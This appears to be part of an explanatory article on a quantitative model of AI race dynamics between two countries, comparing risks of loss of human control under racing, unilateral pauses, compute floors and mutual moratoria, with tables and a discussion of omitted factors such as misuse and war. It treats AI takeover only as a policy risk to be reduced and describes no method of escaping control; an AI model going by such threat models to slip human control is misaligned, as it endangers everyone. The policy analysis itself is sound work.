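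An intervention could mean persuading the rival to stop, giving it safer methods, or disabling its data centres. The winner would have to be able and willing to do one of these, and it would have to succeed quickly. If it doesn't, the follower continues through the upper part of the capability range, where most of the danger lies. Gan also calculates the risk if the danger lasts until both countries have finished:

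| Policy | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if the danger lasts until both finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| The leader follows compute floors that leave 5% for capabilities | 41% | 86% |
| The leader follows compute floors that leave 0.85% for capabilities | 67% | 67% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

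The mutual pause changes the most. Both countries keep to it for two years, and then the follower goes through takeoff with its weaker safety programme. Unless someone stops the follower or makes its AI safer, that AI is still very dangerous. So even a moratorium that covers every developer achieves much less if some of them do little safety work after it ends.

The ranking of the unilateral policies also reverses. The slowest compute floors are the worst of the three if the first arrival ends the danger, and the best if it doesn't. A very slow leader gives the follower little to copy, so the follower also takes longer and learns more about safety on the way. The risk under these floors is 67% in both columns because the follower catches up just as the leader finishes.

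Someone who is unsure which assumption is right can average the two columns, weighting each by how likely its assumption seems. The 12-month pause has a lower average risk than the slowest floors if the chance that the first arrival ends the danger is above about 40%, and a higher one if the chance is below that. The choice between a short pause and a very long slowdown may therefore depend on what people expect the winner to do to the loser, which has little to do with AI research.

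The hand-worked example also changes if both developers eventually build their systems. Assuming the dangers are independent, the total risk without a moratorium is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72%. After a year in which only the careful developer becomes safer, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4, or 68%. It no longer matters who finishes first, so there is no break-even chance and the moratorium always helps. But it lowers the total risk by only four percentage points, because the less careful developer causes most of the danger. If the year's safety research also cut that developer's risk from 60% to 40%, the total would fall to 52%.

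The same thing happens in Gan's model, where making the follower safer greatly increases what the leader's restraint can achieve. These are the risks if the danger lasts until both countries finish:

| Policy | Follower learns half as fast about safety | Follower learns as fast as the leader's usual rate | Follower learns half as fast but adopts half the leader's safety progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
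| Both countries race | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| The leader follows compute floors that leave 7.7% for capabilities | 90% | 51% | 35% |

The leader's pause lowers the risk by 47 points if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety research, but by only five points if the follower ignores it. Sharing research without slowing down achieves little, because racing leaves too little time to learn anything worth sharing.

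Bound developers should therefore publish safety methods that don't reveal how to build stronger models. An unbound developer might or might not use them, especially if they took much time or compute, but a treaty could require it to. If both countries did the same safety research during a 24-month mutual pause, the risk would fall from 7% to about 4%, even if the first arrival ended the danger.

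### Starting from a lower risk

Many people think 75% is much too high, so Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25% for the leader's AI, which makes the total risk of a race 28%. With every other hazard scaled down in the same proportion, the total risk is about 7% if the leader pauses for a year, 6% if both countries pause, and 10% with the compute floors that leave 5% for capabilities. The waiting period still raises the risk, to about 35%. The risk ceiling also raises it, to about 50%, if the regulator lowers the ceiling in the same proportion.

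The ranking stays the same because scaling all the hazards doesn't change how fast anyone moves or how much they learn. It would change if the optimist also thought that safety research was less productive, or that the danger was spread differently over the capability range. The assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes matters just as much. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of about 28% rather than 1% to 2%.

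A lower starting risk makes an agreement harder to sustain, because each country gains less from cooperating. In Gan's game between the two governments, when the starting risk is 25%, cooperation fails almost immediately at the usual monitoring cost and lasts about five months at half that cost. Countries that think AI is only moderately dangerous may therefore have to choose between a partial moratorium and none.

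### What the numbers leave out

Gan's hazard covers only the loss of human control over AI, not people misusing an AI that obeys them, for example to design a weapon or seize power. Lifland and colleagues mention building safeguards against misuse and finding ways to deal with job losses as further reasons to slow down. Both would make extra time more valuable, at least while the dangerous capability stays with developers who maintain the safeguards. If a developer not bound by the moratorium releases the weights of a similar model, anyone can remove its safeguards.

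The 29% also excludes the risk of war. Roussel and colleagues cite research arguing that a race makes a conflict between great powers more likely. A moratorium could also cause one, if a country bombed a data centre to enforce it. So could the defensive intervention that would let the first arrival end the danger, since it would mean disabling a nuclear-armed rival's most important technology project.

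The lost benefits are easier to add to the hand-worked example. Carlsmith's calculation implies that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. With the 1-point figure, the original break-even chance falls only from 25% to 22.5%. During Gan's pause with safety research, customers keep their usual share of compute, so they lose later improvements but not their existing services.

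Gan also assumes that nobody changes plans. Compute keeps doubling every six months, even though a long halt might scare off the investors who pay for it. The leader neither ends its pause early because of an election nor extends it because of an accident, and the follower continues at full speed. A real government that saw the leader stop might join the pause, as Lifland and colleagues hope China would, or it might pool the country's compute in one national project and catch up well before a one-year pause ended.
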